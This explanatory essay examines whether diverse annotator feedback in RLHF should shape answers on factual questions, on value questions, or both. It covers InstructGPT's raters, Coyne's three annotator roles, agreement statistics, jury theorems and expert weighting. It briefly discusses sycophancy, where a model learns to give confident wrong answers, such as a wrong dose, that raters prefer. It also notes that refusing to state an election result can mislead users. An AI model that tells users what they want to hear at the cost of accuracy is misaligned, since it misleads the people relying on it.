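# Should Diverse Human Feedback Shape AI Answers on Factual Questions, or Only on Questions of Value?

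## Human feedback in AI training and the question of its scope

People ask AI chatbots very different kinds of questions. One user asks what maximum daily dose of paracetamol the packet gives for adults. Another asks whether a joke they wrote for a wedding speech is offensive. A third asks whether the herbal tea her grandmother gave to children with a cough is safe. Chatbots run on large language models, which first learn to write from very large collections of text. Developers then adjust the models using ratings or comments on the models' answers from people called annotators. The best-known way of using the ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers like those people have rated highly.

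Many researchers want annotators to be more diverse in culture, social position and outlook than they have been so far. The reason is clear for the joke, since people of different backgrounds take offence at different things. It is much less clear what a wider range of raters could add on the dose, because everyone reads the same dose on the packet. The tea falls somewhere between. The dispute is over whether diverse feedback should shape only answers on moral and cultural matters, or also answers on empirical claims about which most people would ask an expert.

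### How ratings become answers

After its initial training, a language model predicts the next word on a web page, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, do what users ask. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) followed in three steps.

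To collect feedback, an annotator first ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of answers, or 36 pairs for nine answers, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the data yielded about ten times as many comparisons.

Next the researchers trained a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict the annotators' choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

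P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the starting model kept it from fitting quirks in the scores.

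The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the score only through what the annotators know and what their instructions ask of them. If annotators prefer an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose to one that hesitantly gives the right dose, the wrong answer gets the higher score. The result is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. OpenAI's instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, so each annotator judged both facts and values in a single ranking.

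This did not make the model less truthful overall. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should draw only on a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. But an annotator can check a summary against the text on the screen, while checking a dose requires outside knowledge or taking the time to look it up.

Developers have since supplemented or replaced several parts of this procedure. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the main changes. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model supplies ratings that people once gave, judging answers against a written list of principles. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can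 often use a program to check the answer. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that this works only for tasks with a clear ground truth. For open-ended questions, many researchers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria. An AI judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted sum is the reward. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

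Human raters still take part in training. In its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and says the later stages of training aim for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. The newer methods also do not settle the question of scope. An automatic check can grade answers to questions that have an answer key, but the joke has none, and somebody has to write the rubric for the tea question. That person decides what counts as "safe", much as annotators did when they ranked answers.

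### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

Much of the worry about narrow feedback goes back to InstructGPT, which is also the best-documented case of who the raters were. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues chose them from a larger pool on four criteria: whether they agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive, whether they ranked answers the same way, how well they replied to delicate prompts, and for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement for the first two. None of the criteria tested subject knowledge, such as medicine or history.

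Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% (four people) gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had one person (5%) each. An undergraduate degree was the highest qualification for 52.6%, a master's degree for 36.8% and high school for 10.5%. Nobody had a doctorate. About three-quarters were under 35.

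InstructGPT's annotator pool was not predominantly Western by nationality. By contrast, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, reported from 21 survey answers that its annotators were "more likely to be White and American". InstructGPT's feedback was narrow in other ways. Nine in ten survey respondents had a degree, over 96% of the data was in English, and the screening favoured people who already judged as the researchers did. Because of cost, most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so the data rarely showed where annotators would have disagreed. When the researchers compared annotators' judgements, the annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

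Ouyang and colleagues called their raters "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the models would affect, and suggested that the ratings of minority group members might deserve more weight when a text concerns their group. They also tested whether the model had learned only its own raters' preferences. Unscreened contractors who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators in it. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the new contractors came from the same two suppliers, so the test could not detect a bias shared by everyone on those platforms.

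Critics can rightly fault InstructGPT's human feedback on both values and facts. Forty people, most of them young graduates, set the tone for a product used worldwide, and the hiring process did not seek out pharmacists, who could have checked answers about drug doses. It is hard to know how far either criticism applies to later models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their methods, reports that OpenAI gave no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 and the work that followed.

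### The proposal for pluralistic feedback

Much of the criticism of RLHF concerns values alone. *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, a 2024 perspective paper that builds on feminist epistemology, objects that alignment research treats human values as universal and so hides the question of whose values a system follows. The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) go further in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that diversity helps with knowledge as well as ethics. In their view, a person's standpoint, the outlook that social position, culture and experience give them, can also shape scientific beliefs, even those that seem unrelated to it. They draw on the idea of interactive objectivity, which locates objectivity in open discussion among people with different standpoints.

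The paper describes InstructGPT's raters as "almost half American and a third Filipino", which contradicts the table it reprints. Its complaint still holds, because it is based as much on education and the self-selection of users who now click a thumbs-up as on nationality.

They want pluralistic feedback, which developers deliberately collect from differing standpoints without averaging away the disagreements. The agenda has four parts.

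The first step is to choose the annotators. González Barman and colleagues think a pool that mirrors the world's population is hardly feasible, and they do not ask for one. They name gender, ethnicity, age, social class and nationality as natural candidates for the dimensions that matter, and suggest experiments with pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups to see how far this changes a model's answers. They hold that racist or sexist values should not guide the instructions, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding which values to exclude, though they grant that its interpretation is controversial.

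They would then have a pluralistic panel, with members from many backgrounds, write the instructions instead of leaving this to developers alone. OpenAI's staff decided, for example, that a sentence about how people commonly make home-made bombs was highly harmful, but that one excusing Stalin's precautions against his enemies was only potentially harmful. The panel would make such decisions and also monitor the annotators. Its hardest task would be to decide whether a rater who keeps departing from the rules is making mistakes or judging by values that the rules omit.

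González Barman and colleagues propose letting some annotators rate as convinced liberals and others as convinced leftists or conservatives. They would look for balance in the interaction among annotators, whereas developers usually want each annotator to be balanced. Annotators whose first opinions are far apart could discuss and revise their ratings over several rounds, as experts do in a Delphi survey.

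The last element is aggregation, the rule that turns many judgements into one training signal. Among other options, the paper suggests giving more weight to annotators with expertise and a record of trustworthiness on the task, perhaps using peer review or reputation scores.

That last suggestion responds to a difficulty the paper raises with its own position. It argues that moral considerations favor a broad range of feedback, but that accuracy and reliability may suffer if the people giving it lack knowledge of the field. It cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, and raises the possibility that a more varied body of users played a part. The figures cannot settle this, because they compare two versions of a model on one arithmetic task and include no information about who rated what. The general concern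 does not depend on this example. As the paper also notes, annotators may well prefer a short, simple answer to a scientific question over an adequate one, and adding more annotators with the same preference would only strengthen the signal.

Weighting by expertise eases the conflict but does not resolve it. If a pharmacist's rating of the dose counts for nearly everything, the diverse pool has almost no influence on that answer, and the epistemic half of the argument for diversity loses its practical effect. If her rating counts for only slightly more than anyone else's, a confident majority can still outvote her. González Barman and colleagues tie the weight to the task but do not say which tasks call for which weights. The appropriate weight depends on the kind of question the user has asked.

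### Three kinds of question, three positions

A factual question, such as the one about the dose on the packet, has a right answer that does not depend on what anyone believes or values. The answer to a value-laden question, such as the one about the joke, depends on what is good, right, acceptable or important. A survey could settle the factual question of how many wedding guests would say they took offence, but whether the joke is offensive enough to cut is a value judgement. A mixed question needs both evidence and a value judgement. Calling the grandmother's tea safe requires knowing how often and how badly it harms children, and deciding how much risk is tolerable for the relief of a cough.

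Small changes of wording can move a question from one kind to another. "What dose does the packet allow?" is factual, but "How much can I safely take?" is mixed, like the tea question, because "safely" depends on the margin of safety chosen by whoever set the limit.

Contractors marked only 1.1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as asking for a moral judgement and 7.7% as asking for opinionated content, while open question-answering made up 12.4%. They had no label for questions that mixed fact and value. Bringing in diverse annotators only for openly moral prompts would therefore have affected little of the training. Bringing them in for every prompt partly involving values would first have required a way to identify those prompts.

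The most cautious of three positions worth testing would use diverse feedback only on questions of value. People with differing standpoints would judge the joke, and experts, or reference works written by experts, would settle the dose. This position has the advantage of matching how people ordinarily decide whom to trust, but it requires someone to sort the questions and to split cases like the tea into a part for experts and a part for everyone. It would also be a mistake if experts share blind spots that outsiders can see.

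The most ambitious position is that the same diverse pool should be used in the same way for every question. Its supporters argue that facts, too, reach us through people with particular standpoints. Its weak point is accuracy. If broad panels do worse than specialists on medical or historical claims, including them in this way will give users more wrong answers, and the people with the least access to a doctor may well be harmed the most.

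One could also want diverse annotators for both kinds of question, but in different roles. Their judgements of the joke would be part of what makes an answer good, while on the dose they would act as critics and informants. An annotator might object that the answer assumes a tablet strength which pharmacies in her country do not sell, or ask whether the studies behind the limit included people like her, and whether she is right would depend on the evidence. González Barman and colleagues come close to this view, but they still rely on a weighted vote. For annotators to act as critics, a well-founded objection would have to be able to change the answer even if only one layperson raised it, and unfounded objections would have to have no effect, however many people raised them.

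## What annotators supply: the designers' views, evidence or authority

A pharmacist's rating of an answer about a dose and a wedding guest's rating of a joke look the same in the training data, because each records only that someone preferred one answer to another. But they give a developer different reasons to change the model. The pharmacist probably knows the right dose, while the guest is one of the people the joke might offend. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear which kind of reason they are relying on, although this should determine how they collect ratings. He distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

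### Three roles for a rating

In the extension role, annotators judge answers as the designers would. Designers may hire them because they cannot look at tens of thousands of answers themselves. If the designers think an annotator got an answer wrong, they can overrule her, since the aim was only to reproduce their view. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they answered annotators' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

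When ratings serve as evidence, they give designers a reason to believe something, and ignoring them without a good counter-argument is irrational. Coyne separates evidence about the world from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. To provide evidence about the world, annotators need knowledge of the subject. To provide evidence about a community, they need either a good sense of what its members think or simply a place in a representative sample of them. The same ratings can therefore be excellent evidence of one kind and poor evidence of the other. For example, if 80% of annotators believe that a double dose of paracetamol is harmless, that tells a developer a lot about what annotators believe but is almost no evidence that the dose is safe.

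If annotators have authority, the developer has a reason to follow their judgments whether or not they are right. Drivers have a similar reason to keep to a speed limit set by parliament, even if they would have chosen a different one. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has this authority. A group might have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

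One objection is that annotators can hardly have authority over a developer that hires and instructs them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that then supervise those same governments. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but such agencies are usually backed by statute, while a company could dissolve its panel after an unwelcome vote unless a law or contract prevented it. Much of the power also stays with the developer in one of Coyne's examples of authority, a 2022 method called jury learning, because the developer chooses which groups of annotators decide a label and in what proportions.

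### How the role changes the design

Anyone collecting feedback has to select annotators, instruct them, check their work and combine their judgements. Coyne's recommendations for these tasks depend on whether annotators supply the designers' views, evidence or authority. When they supply evidence, the recommendations also depend on what the evidence is about.

| Choice | Extension | Evidence about the world | Evidence about a community | Authority |
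|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | People likely to judge as the designers would | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or good judges of the community's views | A random, representative sample of the public |
| Instructing | Which answer best fits company policy? | Is this answer true, given what you know? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
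| Checking | Agreement with the designers' labels and among annotators | Agreement among annotators | Neither kind of agreement | Neither kind of agreement |
| Combining | Usually a single verdict | Usually a single verdict | The share of annotators on each side | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual default |

InstructGPT's researchers chose contractors who agreed with them, which makes sense if the contractors' job is to extend the researchers' own views. In a survey of community opinion, this screening would exclude the people whose views the researchers did not already know. On factual questions, it helps only where the researchers are right. It may not have made the raters more alike, since the unscreened contractors agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% of the time) than the screened ones. Ouyang and colleagues also generally told raters to skip questions for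 which they lacked the expertise. That rule is suitable when ratings are used as evidence, because it keeps out some uninformed judgements.

The value of diversity also differs by role. Coyne thinks that worries about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced under extension, because a pool that resembles the designers will imitate them best. For community opinion and for authority, the pool should match the population's proportions, perhaps with some extra influence for small minorities. On factual questions, the case for diversity has to rest on the range of things that different annotators know and can notice. The annotator who objects that her pharmacy does not sell the assumed tablet strength adds the same information whether people like her make up 1% of the panel or 40%. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that social position can give some people better access to certain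 facts, and argues that people exposed to a harm can often foresee it when outsiders cannot.

The last row of the table follows from what the developer is trying to learn. If seven of ten pharmacists choose one maximum dose and three choose another, the model still has to give one dose, and voting theorems describe when the majority is likely to be right. If seven of ten people find a joke offensive, the developer is trying to learn how opinion divides, and recording the joke as "offensive" would hide the fact that three of them did not mind it.

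### When agreement is a good check

Developers commonly test the quality of ratings by measuring how often annotators agree. A raw percentage can mislead, because people who label at random will sometimes agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means that annotators agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

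Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Members of the first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time, but because one label was much more common than the other, chance would have produced about 67% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group also judged whether the posts met the criteria for hate speech, but received only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

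The detailed guidelines may not have changed anyone's mind about hatred. They gave people one definition to apply, and the high agreement suggests that people applied it consistently, which is what a designer wants from extension. The agreement doesn't show whether the definition was good. Likewise, twenty raters who copy a wrong dose from the developer's instruction sheet will agree perfectly. Agreement supports a factual claim when the raters know something about the subject and reach their answers independently, because they are then unlikely to all make the same mistake. Even so, pharmacists who all learned from the same mistaken textbook could still give the same wrong answer.

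Data that accurately records a community's preferences can still show low agreement between raters. Suppose that 60% of a community find a joke offensive and 40% do not. Two members picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A developer who removes dissenting raters until agreement reaches 90% will have data that misrepresents the community.

Other checks, such as the size and make-up of the sample, suit this purpose better. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators to represent opinion on a single item, and they mention a project that collected judgements from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples.

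Developers can also check whether each annotator's own answers are stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that survey respondents often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They suggest giving a rater the same item again later, or in different words. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict therefore depends heavily on who stays in the pool, but the result doesn't show which verdict is closer to what people think. Annotators who disagree with one another may all be reporting real opinions, but a developer has much less reason to trust an annotator whose own answers conflict.

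### Four cases

Coyne chooses the annotators' role by asking what would make an answer right, and he applies this test to four examples. Annotators should give evidence about the world when the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and evidence about a community when that community's beliefs determine the right answer. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, either the designers or a representative panel may decide.

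There is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product addresses people. Coyne therefore gives the decision to the designers, whose taste the annotators apply in their ratings. He allows that annotators may know more than the designers about what customers like, in which case their ratings would also count as evidence.

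For Coyne, whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs is a matter of community standards, so annotators should report or represent what the community thinks. As with the wedding joke, counting the people who take offence does not settle whether the model should repeat the words.

Whether an answer about medication dosage is correct is a factual question, and Coyne wants annotators to supply evidence about the world because the designers are no better than they are at judging it. That is a good reason for the designers not to rely on their own judgment, but an ordinary crowd worker is no better at judging dosage than the designers are. Coyne's own rule for selecting annotators points to domain experts, so on dosage his scheme comes close to leaving facts to experts. Laypeople would have a role only where they know something the experts do not.

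The hardest of the four cases is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne gives this decision to annotators with authority. He accepts that there is an objective fact of the matter when he lists his cases, but he later writes of political controversy in general that there seems to be no such fact, or at least that people reasonably disagree about it. These remarks are compatible only if the first is about who won and the second is about whether a chatbot should take a stance, on which there may be no fact.

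Joe Biden won, and no panel's vote could change that. By Coyne's own criterion, who won is a question of evidence. A representative panel could decide whether the model should state the result, state it and explain the dispute, or decline to answer. On this reading, the panel may choose a true answer or no answer, but not a false one.

Refusing to answer can also mislead users. A user who gets a plain answer about the 2016 election and a refusal about the 2020 one will probably conclude that the 2020 result is in doubt. And if controversy is enough to move a claim from the experts to the panel, people who want to suppress an established fact need only stir up enough controversy about it.

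Coyne's worry about legitimacy is still reasonable, because without public input a private company alone decides which disputed claims its many users will hear. A panel could address much of this worry without voting on each claim. It could set a general rule about, for example, whether models should give well-established answers even when a large minority rejects them.

People answer the two kinds of question differently. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up rules for school meals, office clothing, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants said only whether an item had certain features, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. Others read the rule against those features and said whether the item broke it. When the researchers applied the rule mechanically to the first group's answers, they found more violations than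 the second group had. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. It remained when the researchers told people judging features what their judgements were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome".

A developer should therefore not infer what panel members believe about an election from their vote on what a model should state. The effect may differ in size for elections, because the experiment used vague features, such as whether a dog is large, and who won an election is not vague in that way. The result is also evidence against any simple scheme where experts supply the facts and a fixed rule turns them into a verdict. This matters more for questions that mix fact and value.

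### What goes wrong when roles mix

Coyne allows that some combinations of roles make sense. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are drawn at random, which combines evidence with authority. Designers who only want to get the facts right can select annotators for their knowledge, and extension then becomes evidence in practice. But a developer cannot claim that annotators speak for the public after removing those who disagreed with the company. Coyne describes three failures in pipelines, by which he means the whole process from choosing annotators to training the model on their ratings.

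Coyne calls it self-defeat when parts of a pipeline work against each other. InstructGPT's screening favoured applicants who could recognise speech offensive to particular groups, presumably because the researchers lacked that knowledge, but it also favoured those who agreed with the researchers' judgements of sensitive text. An applicant who spotted a slur the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it. He considers this a minor case, but the same design could do more damage on medical questions if developers tested doctors against an answer key the doctors were supposed to improve.

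Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave annotators to choose their own role. An InstructGPT rater looking for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers could apply OpenAI's idea of these words, her own, or the one she thought most people would accept. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains why annotators often agree so little. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues fits this, since people with only a short definition of hate speech disagreed about as much as people who gave their personal view.

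Misattribution occurs when what a developer tells the public about its feedback doesn't match what it does. A company might present its model as following the public's judgement when the company has chosen the raters, written their instructions and discarded the outliers. The public would then seem partly responsible for a harmful answer, although the company had kept control. InstructGPT's developers largely avoided this fault by stating openly whose preferences they used.

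Outsiders have trouble checking what annotators contributed to later models. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public alignment documents from 2017 onwards and compared RLHF to survey research and content moderation. They conclude that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good, filter out or collapse disagreement, and disclose too little for anyone to judge how pluralistic the finished models are.

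### Separate pipelines and how to weigh them

Coyne proposes dividing annotation into separate qualities, each with its own pipeline. For the question about the grandmother's herbal tea, medical specialists could judge what the answer claims about harm to children, people from the grandmother's community could judge whether it describes her practice with respect, and the company could set the tone. Broad labels would have to be dropped. A single rating for helpfulness, for example, mixes a factual matter with matters of taste, since research Coyne cites breaks helpfulness down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

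He also cites experiments in which ratings of separate aspects outperformed overall ratings. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that developers already work partly in this way. They reserve preference data for questions without a right answer and use automatic checks for the rest. The dose falls between the two because it has a right answer, but a program can check it only against a source that somebody has decided to trust.

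Running more pipelines takes more computing power and more people. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human ratings costs about $500,000, and developers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. Each new pipeline would probably repeat some of that waste. Someone would also have to decide which parts of an answer belong to which pipeline.

Coyne acknowledges a further gap in how to weigh the pipelines against each other. Suppose a model writes two answers about a dose. One is correct but curt, and scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone. The other is wrong but warm, and scores 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for tone. If both qualities count equally, the correct answer wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If tone counts double, the wrong answer wins by 1.8 to 1.4, even though the specialists made no mistakes.

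Coyne replies that every method that produces a single reward contains such weights, even if nobody states them. For InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what they really cared about. Coyne adds that developers can ask whether to settle the weights by extension, evidence or authority, as they do with everything else.

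Evidence alone seems unlikely to settle these trade-offs, since no expert can report as a fact how much friendliness is worth an error. The decision would then fall to the company or a representative panel, and either could let a wrong dose through by giving accuracy too little weight, without ever voting on the dose itself. A developer could prevent this by requiring an answer to be accurate before any other score counts. That rule would protect answers about the dose on the packet, but it would help less with the tea, where several answers might be consistent with the evidence and differ in how much risk they allow.

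## How judgements are combined, and why facts and values need different methods

The simplest ways to combine several annotators' judgements of an answer are a majority vote and an average. On factual questions, both can be more accurate than a typical annotator, because people's mistakes often cancel out. But when the question is whether the wedding joke is acceptable, an annotator who disagrees with the majority has not necessarily made a mistake, so a vote or an average may not be cancelling out mistakes at all.

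### When a majority is likely to be right

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and members succeed or fail independently, so one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being correct approaches certainty. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

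The chance that exactly *k* of *n* members are right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*. For nine raters who are each right 60% of the time, adding up the chances of five or more correct votes gives 73%. For 101 such raters, the figure is about 98%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, nine of them produce a correct majority just 27% of the time, and a developer would do better to ask one of them.

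According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never discuss a question can still fail to judge it independently, because they may make the same mistakes after seeing the same evidence or learning the same way of thinking about it. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a popular health myth misleads people. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of nine raters would be right on 70% of questions, compared with 73% if their errors were independent. The loss is greater for larger panels. Even a huge panel would be right on at most about 75% of questions, because it would get nearly every misleading question wrong.

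Copying has a similar effect. In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2020) discuss groups in which each member follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability. A very large group is almost certain to be right if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the chance that a member judging independently is right. When *p* is 60%, the threshold is about 17%. If raters copy 30% of the time, each has a 42% chance of being right when the leader is wrong (0.7 × 0.6), so the majority of a huge panel is right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time.

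This gives a developer a reason to want diverse raters even on factual questions. People with different backgrounds and sources of information are less likely to make the same mistake, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats diversity in these models as independence between judgements. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, uses a related idea when it looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. But diversity of nationality or age helps accuracy only if it brings different sources of error.

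### Averaging estimates

Diversity also matters when people estimate a number. Suppose that three raters estimate how many of every thousand children get a rash from the grandmother's tea. They say 10, 20 and 60, and the true number is 40. Their average is 30, so it is off by 10, while the raters themselves are off by 30, 20 and 20. An identity connects these errors:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates.

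The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Here the raters' average squared error is (900 + 400 + 400) / 3 = 566.7, and the spread is (400 + 100 + 900) / 3 = 466.7. The difference is 100, which is the squared error of the average.

The identity holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the raters are independent or competent. It guarantees that the squared error of the average is no larger than the raters' average squared error. But more disagreement does not necessarily make the average more accurate. If the third rater had said 150, the spread would have risen to 4,066.7, but the average squared error would have risen more, to 4,466.7, and the squared error of the group's average would have grown from 100 to 400. Averaging also does little about a shared bias. Estimates of 10, 15 and 20 average 15, which leaves the group off by 25.

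The identity also does not guarantee that a group will be more accurate than its best member. If the third rater had been a specialist who estimated 38, the group's average would have been about 23, and her estimate alone would have been much more accurate for the developer to use.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, used a simulation and a theorem to support the claim that varied groups can outperform groups made up of the most able individuals. In the simulation, the task was to find the highest value among 2,000 positions on a circle. Each problem solver was a procedure defined by three different numbers from 1 to 20, which made 6,840 possible solvers. The solver with the numbers 3, 11 and 7, for example, checks the position three places ahead and moves there if its value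 is higher, then does the same with 11 and 7, and stops when none of the three steps improves the value. In a team, another solver continues from the point where the last one got stuck.

Ten solvers picked at random did better as a team than the ten that had performed best alone. Hong and Page explained that the best performers tend to be similar, and that this similarity hurts a team more than their ability helps it.

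The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, criticised both the theorem and the simulation. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that another solver can always improve on the point where one is stuck, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. Thompson illustrates the proof with six types of solver. Fifty solvers picked at random will almost certainly include all six types, which together always find the highest value. The best fifty of 10,000 randomly picked solvers will almost certainly all be copies of the best type, which sometimes gets stuck. The varied group therefore does better, but this follows almost directly from the assumptions, and employers cannot hire identical copies of their best applicant.

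Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its explanation. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, which counts the places where two solvers' lists differ. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so she attributed the simulation's result to randomness.

Others have defended Hong and Page. Daniel Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that diversity does explain the result and that Thompson's argument shows diversity needs a clearer measure. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical objections as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomness matters. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) counters with a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive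 diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

That last conclusion seems right, and even a sound version of the theorem would do little to support having a diverse group vote on medical answers. In the theorem, solvers take turns improving one solution, and all of them can tell whether a step is an improvement. Annotators usually work separately to rank finished answers, and many cannot tell which of two answers about a dose is better. The simulation also varied only search methods. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that diversity in the research did not necessarily mean differences of race, gender, age or life experience.

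Earlier research summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

A developer who knows that some raters are more reliable than others can give their votes more weight. If two answers are equally likely at the start and raters err independently, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the log odds that the rater is right:

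weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero because her vote carries no information. If she is right only 40% of the time, her weight is negative, because her vote is a reason to pick the other answer.

A specialist who is right 95% of the time has a weight of ln(19), or 2.94. A rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln(1.5), or 0.41. Seven such raters have a combined weight of 2.84 and eight have 3.24, so the specialist outweighs seven people who all disagree with her, but not eight. If she were right only 80% of the time, four would be enough to outweigh her. Applying the rule therefore requires a realistic estimate of her accuracy, which a job title alone does not provide.

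On a panel with one specialist who is right 95% of the time and eight laypeople who are each right 60% of the time, equal votes give a correct verdict about 81% of the time. The log-odds rule gives 95.02%, only 0.02 percentage points better than the specialist alone, because it overrules her only when all eight laypeople disagree with her, which is rare. This supports the suggestion by González Barman and colleagues to weight annotators by expertise, but it weakens the case for having a diverse pool vote on facts.

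Shared errors also change these calculations. If the eight raters all got their answer from the same forum, their agreement should count as one vote.

### Finding reliable raters without an answer key

Developers can test raters on questions with known answers, but they often have few such questions. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reliability from the raters' own answers. A computer starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each rater matches them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who matched more often, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. The full method also estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error, such as calling a safe dose dangerous.

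A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of a long list of yes-or-no questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If they err independently and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, these figures fit accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. They also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, so choosing between the two sets requires assuming that the raters are right more often than wrong.

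The method can fail badly when most raters share a false belief. If eight raters accept a health myth and one pharmacist rejects it, the method will score the pharmacist as unreliable and give their answers less weight. Including a few questions that specialists have already answered would help a developer catch this.

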